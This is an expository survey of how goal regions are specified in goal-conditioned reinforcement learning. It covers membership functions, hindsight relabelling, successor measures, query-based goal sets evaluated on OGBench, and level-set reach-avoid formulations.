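# Specifying goal and reward regions in reinforcement learning by functions instead of lists of states

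## Goals, rewards and sets of states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer decides what earns the reward. In robotics and navigation, the agent usually earns it by reaching a goal, which designers often specify as one state of the world for the agent to reproduce, or as a sample of such states. But in most tasks, many different states are acceptable. If the task is to put a kettle on a stove, for example, the robot's elbow can be in many positions and a drawer can be open by any amount. A designer can instead specify the whole region of acceptable states with a function: an explicit formula, a probability density, a trained classifier, a description in words, or a vector that a pre-trained agent turns into behaviour.

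### The basic terms

Take a robot arm that must put a cube on a mark on a table. The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, how far the gripper is open, the velocities of the moving parts, and the position and orientation of the cube. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, a benchmark of simulated tasks that includes this one, use 28 numbers for the state. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step. In their version it consists of five numbers, which move the hand along three axes, turn the gripper, and open or close it. An *observation* is what the agent receives, which may be the state itself or only a camera image from which it must infer the state. (Park and colleagues made the arm transparent in their images, so that it never hides anything that matters.)

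A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Rewards are *discounted*, meaning that later ones count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γᵗ. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm with γ = 0.98, so a reward a hundred steps away had about 13% of its full weight.

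The *value function* of a policy π gives the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows π from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The *Q-function* is the same quantity with the first action also fixed. Training changes the policy to increase these values.

In the cube task, success depends on three of the 28 numbers, the coordinates of the cube. The other 25 are *nuisance variables*, parts of the state that have no bearing on whether the cube is on the mark. The *goal set* G contains every state in which the task counts as achieved, which here means every possible combination of arm, gripper and velocities with the cube on the mark. The *indicator reward* is 1 if the current state lies in G and 0 otherwise. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) use this same formulation for their experiments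 in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They argue that it is often hard to tell whether an agent is getting closer to a goal, for example in a maze, but easy to tell when it has arrived.

The designer decides which states belong in G, and that choice affects what a success rate means. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) uses two simulated tasks with different success rules. In one, an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and both the block and the agent must end near their target positions. In the other, the OGBench cube task, the cube must come within 4 cm of its target and the arm may finish anywhere. The second rule better matches the plain meaning of "put the cube there", but it also lets a random policy score high in the paper's planning tests, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

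### A list, a membership function or a distribution

The designer can convey G to a learning algorithm in several ways. She can provide a *list* of a few hundred recorded states in which the cube sits on the mark. She can write or train a *membership function*, which takes any state and returns whether it is in G, or the probability that it is. Or she can supply a *probability distribution* over states that is concentrated on the goal set.

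A membership function can be used to check whether any given state is a goal, but it provides no examples of goal states, whereas a list consists of examples and can't be used to classify new states. A distribution can serve both purposes, since one can draw samples from it and can often compute the probability of a given state. Unlike a set, it also encodes which goal states are more common than others. If the gripper happened to be open in nearly all the recorded successes, a distribution fitted to them will rate a closed gripper as unlikely, even though the gripper's position doesn't matter to the task.

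A literal list of goal states fails in a continuous space because, as *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) points out, a random trajectory will never reach a goal state exactly. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) also notes that states rarely repeat in training data, so a test for equality between two states almost always returns zero. The paper instead tests whether a state belongs to a set.

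A list of recorded states can cover only a tiny fraction of the goal region. With the cube's three coordinates fixed at the mark, dividing each of the remaining 25 into ten intervals gives 10²⁵ boxes, and a million recorded states can occupy at most one in 10¹⁹ of them. Many of the boxes are physically impossible (the arm cannot pass through the table, for example), but excluding them still leaves far too many for the list to cover.

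The list therefore needs a rule for extending it to states that are not on it. The obvious rule is to accept any state close enough to a listed one, but the result depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance over all 28 numbers, a state with the cube 10 cm off the mark and the arm posed exactly as in a recorded success may pass, while a state with the cube on the mark and the arm folded away fails. If distance is measured only over the cube's coordinates, the first state fails and the second passes. A classifier trained on the list would draw a different boundary around the same points. Each of these rules is a membership function, or becomes one once someone sets a threshold, so a designer who supplies only a list in a continuous space leaves the choice of function to whatever the learning algorithm does with that list.

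### One policy for many goals

Training a separate policy for every position of the mark would be wasteful, so *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains one policy that takes the goal as an extra input. This policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) formalises this by adding to the ordinary problem a space of possible goals, a distribution from which goals are drawn, and a map from each state to the goal it achieves. The agent then maximises its expected discounted reward averaged over goals. For the cube, the map could return the cube's coordinates.

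OGBench tests whether an agent trained only on recorded, reward-free data can reach given goal states, including when it must join pieces of different trajectories, plan over long horizons, work from images or handle randomness. Any state can be a goal, and each goal specifies the complete state, including the arm's pose. However, the official success criterion for the cube does not depend on the arm's pose, so the agent is given a single state as its goal but succeeds by reaching any state in a larger set.

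The indicator reward creates a difficulty for all such training, because an untrained agent almost never earns it. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent must produce a random target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, and an agent that never stumbles on the right one receives the same reward at every step and learns nothing. In their experiments a standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 switches. Their remedy, *hindsight relabelling*, took the same algorithm to 50. It works like this:

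1. Choose a starting state and a goal, run the current policy, and record the trajectory.
2. Compute the reward of every step against the original goal and store the steps. Early in training nearly all of them are failures.
3. Pick a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, and find a goal that this state satisfies.
4. Compute the rewards again as if that had been the goal all along, and store this second copy too.
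5. Train on a mixture of both copies.

If an arm was supposed to bring the cube to the left-hand mark but dropped it on the right, its attempt is still a good demonstration of how to bring a cube to the right. The relabelling is legitimate because the goal affected only the agent's choice of actions, not how the world responded to them. It requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. For step 3, Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results by drawing four or eight later states at random for each time step.

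Hindsight Experience Replay tested goal relabelling on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The underlying algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. When the all-or-nothing reward was replaced with one based on the object's distance from the target, the algorithm solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced its reward. A more carefully designed distance reward might have done better, but the results on these three tasks show that a smoother reward is not always easier to learn from.

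In hindsight relabelling, a goal can be a set of states rather than a single state. "Hindsight Experience Replay" (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) defines each goal g by a predicate f_g, a function that returns 1 or 0 for each state, and the agent succeeds in any state where f_g(s) = 1. The only other requirement is a way to find, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. A predicate can require an exact match to a full state, but the goals in the paper's robot arm experiments were object positions, with a tolerance, and did not include the arm's joint angles.

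Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) point out in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* that a state an agent reaches belongs to many goal sets at once, so the trajectory that led there is a success for every one of them. An episode that ends with the cube at some spot and the gripper closed shows how to get the cube to that spot, how to close the gripper, and how to do both. Relabelling the episode with its complete final state keeps only the narrowest of these goals. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) likewise compares relabelling by full states with versions that use the structure of goals written in logic.

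### The value of a goal set

One more piece of mathematics connects sets to values. The *successor measure* of a policy is the discounted number of visits that the policy can be expected to make to a given set of states. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, define it for sets of state-action pairs. For a set X of states, their definition becomes

$$M^\pi(X \mid s, a) = P_0(X) + \gamma P_1(X) + \gamma^2 P_2(X) + \cdots$$

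Here P_t(X) is the probability that the agent is in X after t steps if it starts in state s, takes action a and then follows π.

Now let the reward be the indicator of a goal set G. The expected reward at time t is the probability of being in G at time t, because the expectation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Adding up over time with discounting gives

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = P_0(G) + \gamma P_1(G) + \gamma^2 P_2(G) + \cdots = M^\pi(G \mid s, a)$$

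The value of an indicator reward, in other words, is the successor measure of the goal set.

With γ = 0.98, the measure of the entire state space is 1/(1 − γ) = 50, the highest score any policy can get. An arm that gets the cube onto the mark at step 10 and leaves it there scores 0.98¹⁰ × 50, or about 41. An arm that knocks the cube off again one step later scores about 0.8. So this reward strongly favors staying in the goal set over touching it briefly. Florensa and colleagues wanted to reward reaching the set, even briefly, so they ended each episode on arrival and left out the discount. The total reward is then 1 or 0, and its expectation is the probability of reaching the set within the time limit. Some papers, including *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024), multiply the measure by 1 − γ to turn it into a probability distribution over states. The first arm's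 score becomes 0.82, its share of discounted time spent in G.

The successor measure depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics, but not on the reward. Someone who has learned it for a policy can therefore compute that policy's value for any goal set or other reward function without further training. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this point. For a fixed policy, the value of two non-overlapping goal sets together is the sum of their separate values.

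This does not hold for the best achievable values, because the best policy for one target state is generally not the best for another. Blier and colleagues note that values learned separately for each target state contain no information about how to optimise a mixture of targets. A goal set therefore cannot be treated as a collection of single-state problems. A separate obstacle is that a single state in a continuous space usually has measure zero.

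*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) also separates the data from the reward. It introduces ExORL, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can learn a task from data that an exploring agent gathered without any knowledge of that task. After the data is collected, the experimenter evaluates a reward function on every stored step. This requires a function because a list of goal states would give almost every step a reward of zero.

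### Order

A goal set cannot express the order in which things must happen. Membership depends on a single state, so two trajectories that reach the same state achieve the same goal, whatever came before. Suppose a robot arm must ring a bell and then place a cube. If ringing the bell leaves no trace in the state, the final state is the same whether the arm rang it before placing the cube, afterwards or not at all.

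A goal set constrains only a single state, but this is enough for some tasks that require a sequence of actions. In one OGBench task, the arm has to unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it again. The goal specifies only the final arrangement of the objects, and the physics of the locks and drawers determines the sequence. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal more generally as a set of constraints on "one or several consecutive states". A designer can make a goal set depend on earlier events by adding memory to the state. For example, if a bell must ring before a cube lands, she can add a bit that switches on when the bell rings and require it to be on when the cube lands. She has to know beforehand which parts of the history will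 matter.

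## The case for keeping to single goal states

Whoever defines a goal set has to decide which parts of the state matter, and decide again for each new task. Single goal states avoid this decision. Any state in a log of past behaviour can serve as a goal, so the log provides training tasks without annotation, and the designer doesn't have to write a reward function. After training, a user who wants the cube on the mark gives the agent one state or photograph in which it is there.

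Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) argue in *PathBridger* that for many tasks an outcome is much easier to specify than a useful reward for every step. A badly chosen reward can also favour shortcuts that the designer did not want. The method in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) is simple. It combines hindsight relabelling with imitation, so the agent learns to repeat the actions that led to a state whenever that state is its goal.

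Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, tried this on three standard test problems that were not built for it. They ignored the problems' rewards and let the agent choose its own goals from the possible observations. In a small grid world with a cliff, the agent found the best route slightly sooner than the same algorithm trained on the original reward. On a frozen lake, where two moves in three slip sideways, it took two to three times as long as that algorithm to reach similar performance. Its success on any particular goal varied widely during training, though the average over goals was steadier. But a user can send the trained agent to any observation in the environment, not just the one that originally carried a reward.

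### Recent work with single goals

Contrastive methods turn goal reaching into a matching problem. Each state-action pair in the training data comes with a state from later in the same trajectory, and a network learns to pick out that state from the later states of the other pairs in the batch. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, treat the network's output as an estimate of the discounted probability of visiting the goal state. This probability (a density in a continuous space) is the successor measure of one state, scaled by 1 − γ. It is also a Q-function for a reward proportional to the probability that the next step lands on the goal. *ViSA* (2026), another contrastive method, starts from the same kind of reward.

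This loop involves no human judgement, so it can run about as fast as the hardware allows. Bortkiewicz and colleagues ran both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor and trained a simulated four-legged robot for 10 million steps in about ten minutes. This was up to 22 times faster than the earlier code for contrastive reinforcement learning.

Single goals also make for cleaner theory. In *skill learning*, an agent practises without rewards until an observer could tell from its behaviour which of its skills it is using. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, asked why such skills should later help it reach goals. They define *goal sensitivity* as the average gain from telling the agent the right goal instead of a random one. With N states, each of them a possible goal,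 they prove that

$$\text{average performance} = \text{goal sensitivity} + \frac{1}{N}$$

when performance is the (1 − γ)-scaled count of discounted visits to the goal. They then show that the matching measure of skill diversity rises and falls with goal sensitivity, within bounds. The 1/N is there because the agent is in exactly one state at a time. Its visiting probabilities add up to 1 over all the goals, so an agent that ignores its instructions scores 1/N on average. Goal sets that overlap have no such fixed baseline. Modirshanechi and colleagues list goals that fix only part of the state as a limitation of their framework.

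### When the nearest member is enough

Even if most tasks accept any state in a region, one can argue that the agent doesn't need to know about the region, because it can pick one state in it and go there.

Under two conditions this is exactly right. Suppose that each action has only one possible result (the dynamics are *deterministic*) and that the episode ends on first arrival, with a reward of 1. Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. The best achievable value is then γ raised to the power d(s, g), as Choi and colleagues note. Any route into a goal set G has to enter it at some particular member g, and it can't get there in fewer than d(s, g) steps. Therefore

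$$V^*(s, G) = \max_{g \in G} \gamma^{d(s,g)} = \max_{g \in G} V^*(s, g)$$

and aiming at the nearest member is optimal.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) proves a version of this that also covers "and" and "not". It assumes deterministic dynamics, goals that end the episode, and tasks that differ only in their rewards at those goals. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) finds that two learned value functions are then enough for every task, one trained with all goals desirable and one with none. For each goal, the agent uses the first function if the goal is in the task's goal set and the second if it isn't. With 16 goals, the two functions cover all 65,535 non-empty goal sets.

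This result supports the single-goal view less than it seems to, because the nearest member of the goal set depends on the agent's current state and has to be found by searching the set. A user who supplies one photograph of a finished task is giving an arbitrary member, in which the robot arm may be in an awkward pose on the far side of the table.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Now suppose the results of actions are random. An agent's goal is to reach either state A or state B, and it chooses once between two actions. Action 1 leads to A or to B with probability 1/2 each. Action 2 leads to A with probability 0.6 and to a dead end otherwise.

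| | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Action 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A is the easier single goal, and action 2 is the best way to reach it. An agent that aims at the easiest member therefore takes action 2 and fails four times in ten, although action 1 can't fail. (An agent that aimed at B, the harder member, would take action 1 and succeed every time, but only by luck.)

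Adding up the best values doesn't work either. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that when two goals exclude each other, the best probability of achieving one or the other is at most the sum of their separate best probabilities. Here that sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is no help as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The true value is 1, but the two single-goal values show only that it lies between their maximum and their sum.

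An example in the same paper shows that randomness alone does not cause the trouble. Five states stand in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. It must reach either end and then jump back to the middle on the next move. Moves to the left succeed with probability p_L and moves to the right with probability p_R, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. The agent can retry until it reaches an end, so the attempt can fail only on the final jump. Always going left succeeds with probability p_L and always going right with p_R, and Cifuentes notes that the better of these two is optimal. Aiming at the better end works because no action can reach one end by missing the other, as action 1 can in the A-or-B problem.

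Cifuentes's main argument relies on either-or goals. He shows that an agent competent at enough goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model by offering the agent such choices. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two goals, so a good agent favours the easier one, and its choices gradually reveal the environment's probabilities.

Single-goal policies can all miss the best action when an action may lead to any of several goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a problem with one action for every non-empty subset of the goals. The action leads to a random member of its subset and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the subset's size. With two goals, A and B, the penalty is 0.5 for going surely to either one, but only 0.125 for the action that leads to one of them at random. An agent that wants only A should go surely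 to A, which nets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the random action nets only 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 on average. An agent that will accept either goal should take the random action, which nets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Neither single-goal policy ever takes that action, so even a lucky choice between the two policies doesn't help. With n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 goal sets has a different best action.

That is a worst case, and ordinary noise does less damage. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their combined policies stayed optimal or very close to it in experiments with random transitions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the noise in a grid of rooms with 16 goals, replacing the intended move with a random one up to half the time. The combined policies stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became common. In a grid like this, the agent can usually correct a slip in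 a few steps, which the A-or-B agent cannot do.

Random transitions can also bias hindsight relabelling, according to an earlier result by Schroecker and Isbell cited in *Goal-Conditioned Q-learning as Knowledge Distillation* (Levine and Feizi, 2023). For example, if an agent buys lottery tickets, relabelling assigns the goal "win" only to the tickets that won, so every record with that goal shows a purchase leading to a win.

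### Reaching, staying and counting visits

So far, episodes have ended when the agent reaches the goal, but many tasks continue after that. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of balancing a pole, which must remain upright until the episode ends. A designer may want the agent to reach the goal once, to stay there, or to collect as many discounted visits as possible. These aims are equivalent if the episode ends on arrival, because the agent cannot stay and can visit at most once.

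Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, for a single goal state g and no time limit, the same fixed policies are optimal for discounted first arrival and for discounted visits, even when the episode continues after arrival. They write the total value of visits as the discounted value of getting to g multiplied by the value of all visits from g onwards. A policy that gets to g fastest from everywhere also returns to g fastest after leaving it, so it maximises both factors.

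The argument fails for a region because the second factor depends on where the agent entered. Suppose, in a deterministic task, that the goal is to have the cube anywhere in a tray whose near edge slopes. The arm can drop the cube on the near edge at step 5, where it stays for one step and then slides out for good, or place it on the flat part at step 8, where it stays. With γ = 0.98, the near edge scores higher by first arrival, 0.90 to 0.85, but the flat part scores higher when visits are counted, 42.5 to 0.90.

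Counting discounted visits to a goal region can also favor a controller that doesn't stay there. At γ = 0.98, a controller that holds a pole upright for 60 steps and then drops it for good collects about 70% of the possible discounted visits, while one that takes 60 steps to swing the pole up and then holds it forever collects about 30%. Someone who needs the pole to stay up wants the second controller. The criterion in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) would pick it, because it counts a policy as functional if the policy reaches the goal set and remains there with high probability.

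Time limits can also change which action is best, even when there is only one goal state. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a river either by jumping, which succeeds 8% of the time, or by taking a slow, safe bridge. The better choice depends on the deadline, the discount, and whether the agent must arrive by a certain time or be there at exactly that time.

### Rewards for any one of many goals

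Levine and Feizi trained agents that receive a list of up to 200 goals and earn a reward for every step they spend at any goal on the list. They designed two environments in which heading for the nearest goal is a poor strategy.

In DriveSeek, which is deterministic, the agent moves across a square at constant speed and can turn by at most half a radian per step. It can't stop on a goal, so it needs a curve that passes through many of them, and the nearest goal may lie in a bad direction for reaching the rest. In NoisySeek, the agent can move up to one unit per step, and then random noise with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction shifts it. Each goal is a cell one unit wide. An agent that aims at the centre of a lone goal lands in it about 15% of the time, while one that aims at the middle of a three-by-three block of goals lands in one of them about 75% of the time. The agents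 that Levine and Feizi trained learned to pass up nearby isolated goals for a cluster further away.

Training agents to pursue lists of goals is harder than training them for single goals. The state an agent reaches does not determine which list of 200 goals to relabel it with, and the reward doesn't identify which goal on the list was reached. Levine and Feizi's network encodes each goal separately, with a switch on each encoding, and learns how strongly the predicted value responds to each switch. This method clearly beat the standard algorithm in both environments. They suggest that such agents could keep "backup" goals, so that one unreachable goal would not mean total failure.

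### Planners and learned representations

Defenders of single goals can argue that the policy doesn't need to handle regions, because a planner can pick one state in the region for the policy to reach, or a learned goal representation can map the region's states to a single goal.

The planner in Choi and colleagues' system proposes several states a fixed number of steps ahead and scores each one by the value of reaching it multiplied by the value of reaching the final goal from there. It picks the best, carries out a few actions and plans again. A similar planner could choose among the members of a goal set and reconsider at every step. This would be exact when dynamics are deterministic and only first arrival counts, and probably good enough when mistakes are easy to correct. In the A-or-B problem, it would compare 0.6 for A with 0.5 for B and take action 2, and replanning can't help once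 the agent is in a dead end. A planner that added up each action's chances over both members would choose correctly, but it would have to check whether every predicted outcome was in {A, B}. It would therefore need the membership function that single goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

A learned representation can do better by giving A and B the same code, which makes them one goal that action 1 reaches with certainty. This works only if the representation merges exactly those states that are equivalent for the task. Choi and colleagues count an episode as a success when the state comes within a tolerance of the goal under a "task-dependent" map, so their single goals already stand for regions that someone chose. Without such a choice, success rates can be much lower. On OGBench's manipulation tasks, Vélez García and colleagues measured an average success rate of 24.5% with full-state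 goals and 55.0% with goal sets.

Åström and colleagues had the same problem in their third environment, where a car must get past a point on a hill at any speed. Their goals are complete observations, which fix the car's speed as well as its position, so their method ignores many ways of succeeding. They are now extending the method to ranges. A representation that dropped speed would solve this task, but it would be useless for a task in which the car has to stop at the top.

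## Writing the goal set as an explicit function

A designer who knows which variables matter can write the membership function herself. For the cube task, she needs only one line, which puts a state in the goal set if the cube is within 4 cm of the mark. A colleague can read that line and change the distance to 2 cm. A trained classifier's boundary depends on thousands of weights, and people can locate it only by testing states one at a time.

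Most hand-written goal sets have the same form, a *projection* plus a tolerance. The projection φ keeps the parts of the state that matter and drops the nuisance variables. With a reference state g in which the task is achieved, and a tolerance ε, the goal set is

$$G = \{\, s : \lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(g) \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Any successful state can serve as g, because the projection discards the arm's pose. (Choosing ε is a problem of its own.)

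A one-line goal function can still contain mistakes, though a reader can find them. The OGBench simulator multiplies positions in metres by ten, so a tolerance of 4 cm must be written as 0.40 in the code, as Vélez García and colleagues explain. Typing 0.04 would set the tolerance to 4 mm, and the programmer would probably blame the agent for the resulting failures. Angles also need care, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction. The simulator stores the cube's *yaw*, its rotation about the vertical axis, as a cosine and a sine. Two yaws that differ by δ are then 2 sin(δ/2) apart, so a tolerance of 20° becomes 0.347.

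### Making the projection an input

Usually the designer fixes φ before training, and a task with a different φ needs a new policy. Vélez García and colleagues designed *Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling* to avoid this. The user gives the trained agent a reference state g together with a *query* q, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each number in the state. A 1 means that the number has to match g, and a 0 marks a nuisance variable. The distance between a state and the reference counts only the active entries:

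$$d_q(s, g) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_i q_i \,(s_i - g_i)^2$$

where |q| is the number of ones. The success predicate is 1 if this distance is at most a tolerance ε_q, which may depend on the query, and 0 otherwise. A query made up entirely of ones brings back the ordinary full-state goal.

Here is a made-up example in the cube task's 28-number state, with positions in the simulator's units of 10 cm:

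| Part of the state | Entries | Reference g | State s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, hand and gripper | 0–18 | hand above the cube | hand withdrawn |
| Cube position | 19–21 | 1.0, −0.5, 0.2 | 1.2, −0.4, 0.2 |
| Cube yaw (cosine, sine) | 26–27 | 1, 0 (0°) | 0.87, 0.50 (30°) |

Entries 22 to 25 repeat the cube's orientation in a different encoding. A query for the cube's position selects entries 19 to 21. The distance is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0²)/3, or about 0.017. This is less than the distance for a cube exactly 4 cm away, which is 0.4²/3, or about 0.053, so s is a success.

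A query for position and yaw also switches on entries 26 and 27. The 30° error adds about 0.27 to the sum, and the distance rises to about 0.064. With one averaged distance, a very accurate position can make up for a poor angle. When they tested their agents, Vélez García and colleagues gave position and yaw separate tolerances and required both to be met. Under that rule, s fails because a 30° error corresponds to a distance of 0.52, well over 0.347. The withdrawn hand does not affect either query.

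The network still receives the whole current state, since it can't steer an arm without knowing where the arm is. It also receives the query and two masked vectors, one made from s and one from g. These keep the active entries and replace all the others with filler numbers that the network learns. (Zeros or random numbers worked less well as filler.) Training wraps around an existing goal-conditioned algorithm and a fixed set of recorded trajectories:

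1. Draw a recorded step: a state, an action and the next state.
2. Draw a reference state g. For the value function this is the current state 20% of the time, a later state of the same trajectory 50% of the time, and a random state from the data otherwise. For the policy it is always a later state, usually a near one.
3. Draw a query q. In 15% of cases it activates every entry and in another 15% a random scatter of entries. In the rest it activates one to four unbroken runs of entries, each covering 15% to 40% of the state.
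4. Build the masked vectors and compute the success predicate.
5. Update the algorithm with its usual rule.

Ordinary hindsight relabelling has no step 3. The runs are a simple substitute for labels because neighbouring entries tend to describe the same object. With 28 entries, the shortest run is about four entries long, so a query for the three cube coordinates alone would almost never appear in training. The agents still handled that query, which suggests that they generalise across queries.

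### Results on OGBench

Vélez García and colleagues tested the method with five learning algorithms on eight OGBench tasks, using five random seeds for each combination. One algorithm imitates the recorded actions, one is contrastive, and one estimates the number of steps to the goal. The other two are value-based. GCIVL learns only the values of states, while GCIQL also learns a Q-function. The researchers did no tuning, and they trained with larger batches than OGBench but for 200,000 updates instead of a million.

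The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five algorithms. "Random blocks" is the method described above. "Physical parts" draws its queries from a hand-written list of meaningful groups, such as the cube's position or the gripper. "Fixed projection" trains only on the variables in the official success rule.

| Tasks | Full-state goals | Random blocks | Physical parts | Fixed projection |
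|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (5 tasks) | 24.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| PointMaze (2 tasks) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
| AntMaze (1 task) | 55.4 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

On manipulation tasks, the queries recovered most of the gain from the fixed projection, and knowing what the entries meant gave no further improvement on average. PointMaze served as a control because its state is only the position of a point, which leaves nothing to ignore. Scores there barely changed.

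In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a place in a maze, and the official rule ignores its legs. Random-block queries lowered the average from 55 to 50, although the method ought to help with so many nuisance variables and the fixed projection raised the average to 80. GCIVL fell from 82 to 54 and GCIQL from 61 to 30, while the imitation method rose from 18 to 44. Vélez García and colleagues report that the method's gains track those of the fixed projection across tasks, but AntMaze is a clear exception. They warn that training on a mixture of queries may cause interference between them, which is a plausible explanation here, but they didn't test it.

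The results behind the manipulation average also vary widely, with no obvious simple pattern. In one task with two cubes, the distance-based algorithm scored 9 with the fixed projection and 49 with random blocks. In another, GCIQL scored 88 with the fixed projection and 32 with random blocks.

A second experiment tested whether a user can really change the goal set after training. Vélez García and colleagues took a GCIQL agent trained on a single-cube task and gave it seven different queries without retraining. For comparison, they gave an agent trained on full-state goals the same reference states. These are the success rates in per cent:

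| Query | Full-state agent | Agent with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93 | 100 |
| Cube yaw | 58 | 57 |
| Cube position and yaw | 52 | 29 |
| Cube position in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Hand position | 78 | 98 |
| Hand position and yaw | 72 | 99 |
| Hand position, yaw and gripper opening | 59 | 85 |

For five of the seven, the answer is a clear yes. But the agent with queries did much worse than the full-state agent when it had to get the cube's position and yaw right together. Vélez García and colleagues suggest gaps in the data or interference between the active variables as the cause. The scoring also matters, because an episode counts as a success if the state satisfies the query at any moment. A cube that only passes through the right angle therefore satisfies the yaw query, while the combined query requires the right angle and position at the same moment.

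### Level-set functions

A query can only require agreement with a reference state. It can't express "the drawer is open by at least 10 cm", "the cube is to the left of the mug" or "the cube is on either mark". Control theory describes goal sets more flexibly, using a function l(s) that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. The goal set is then a *level set* of l (strictly, a sublevel set). *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) used one function of this kind for the states to reach and a second for the states to avoid.

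For the cube task, l(s) is the cube's distance from the mark minus 4 cm. For a box with centre p and side lengths L, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$l(s) = \max_i \left( |s_i - p_i| - L_i/2 \right)$$

The region can have any shape and can be in several pieces. To combine regions, the designer needs only a minimum, a maximum and a change of sign:

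$$l_{A \cup B} = \min(l_A, l_B) \qquad l_{A \cap B} = \max(l_A, l_B) \qquad l_{\text{not } A} = -l_A$$

The maximum of two numbers is at most zero only if both are, so it gives the intersection. States exactly on the boundary count as both inside and outside, which rarely matters. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives successes a score of zero or more, so the minimum means "and" and the maximum means "or".

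Suppose the cube must end up in a tray 30 cm by 20 cm but outside a circle of radius 6 cm around a mug. The tray's centre is at (0, 0) and the mug's is at (8, 4). The combined function is max(l_tray, −l_mug). A cube at (12, 4) is 3 cm inside the tray, so l_tray = −3. It is also 4 cm from the mug's centre, so l_mug = −2 and −l_mug = 2. The maximum is 2, so the cube fails by 2 cm. At (−5, 4), l_tray = −6 and −l_mug = −7, so the maximum is −6 and the cube passes with 6 cm to spare.

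An indicator reward doesn't provide this margin. The margin is harder to interpret, though, when the conditions use different units. If one is in centimetres and another in degrees, the sign of the maximum is still correct, but its size means little until someone decides how many degrees to treat as equivalent to a centimetre.

### Values for reaching and avoiding

So far l describes states. An agent also needs to know which states it can reach the goal set from. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) scores a trajectory that has to reach something by its best margin at any time, and one that has to avoid something by its worst. Hsu and colleagues combine the two. Let h(s) be positive in the states to avoid, such as collisions. The score of a trajectory is

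$$\min_{\tau} \; \max\left\{\, l(s_\tau), \; \max_{\kappa \le \tau} h(s_\kappa) \,\right\}$$

For each time τ, this takes the larger of two numbers: the target margin at τ, and the worst collision margin up to τ. It then picks the time at which the result is lowest. The score is at most zero exactly when the trajectory enters the goal set without a collision beforehand. The value V(s) is the lowest score that any sequence of actions can achieve from s, and it satisfies

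$$V(s) = \max\left\{\, h(s), \; \min\{\, l(s), \; \min_a V(s') \,\} \right\}$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to.

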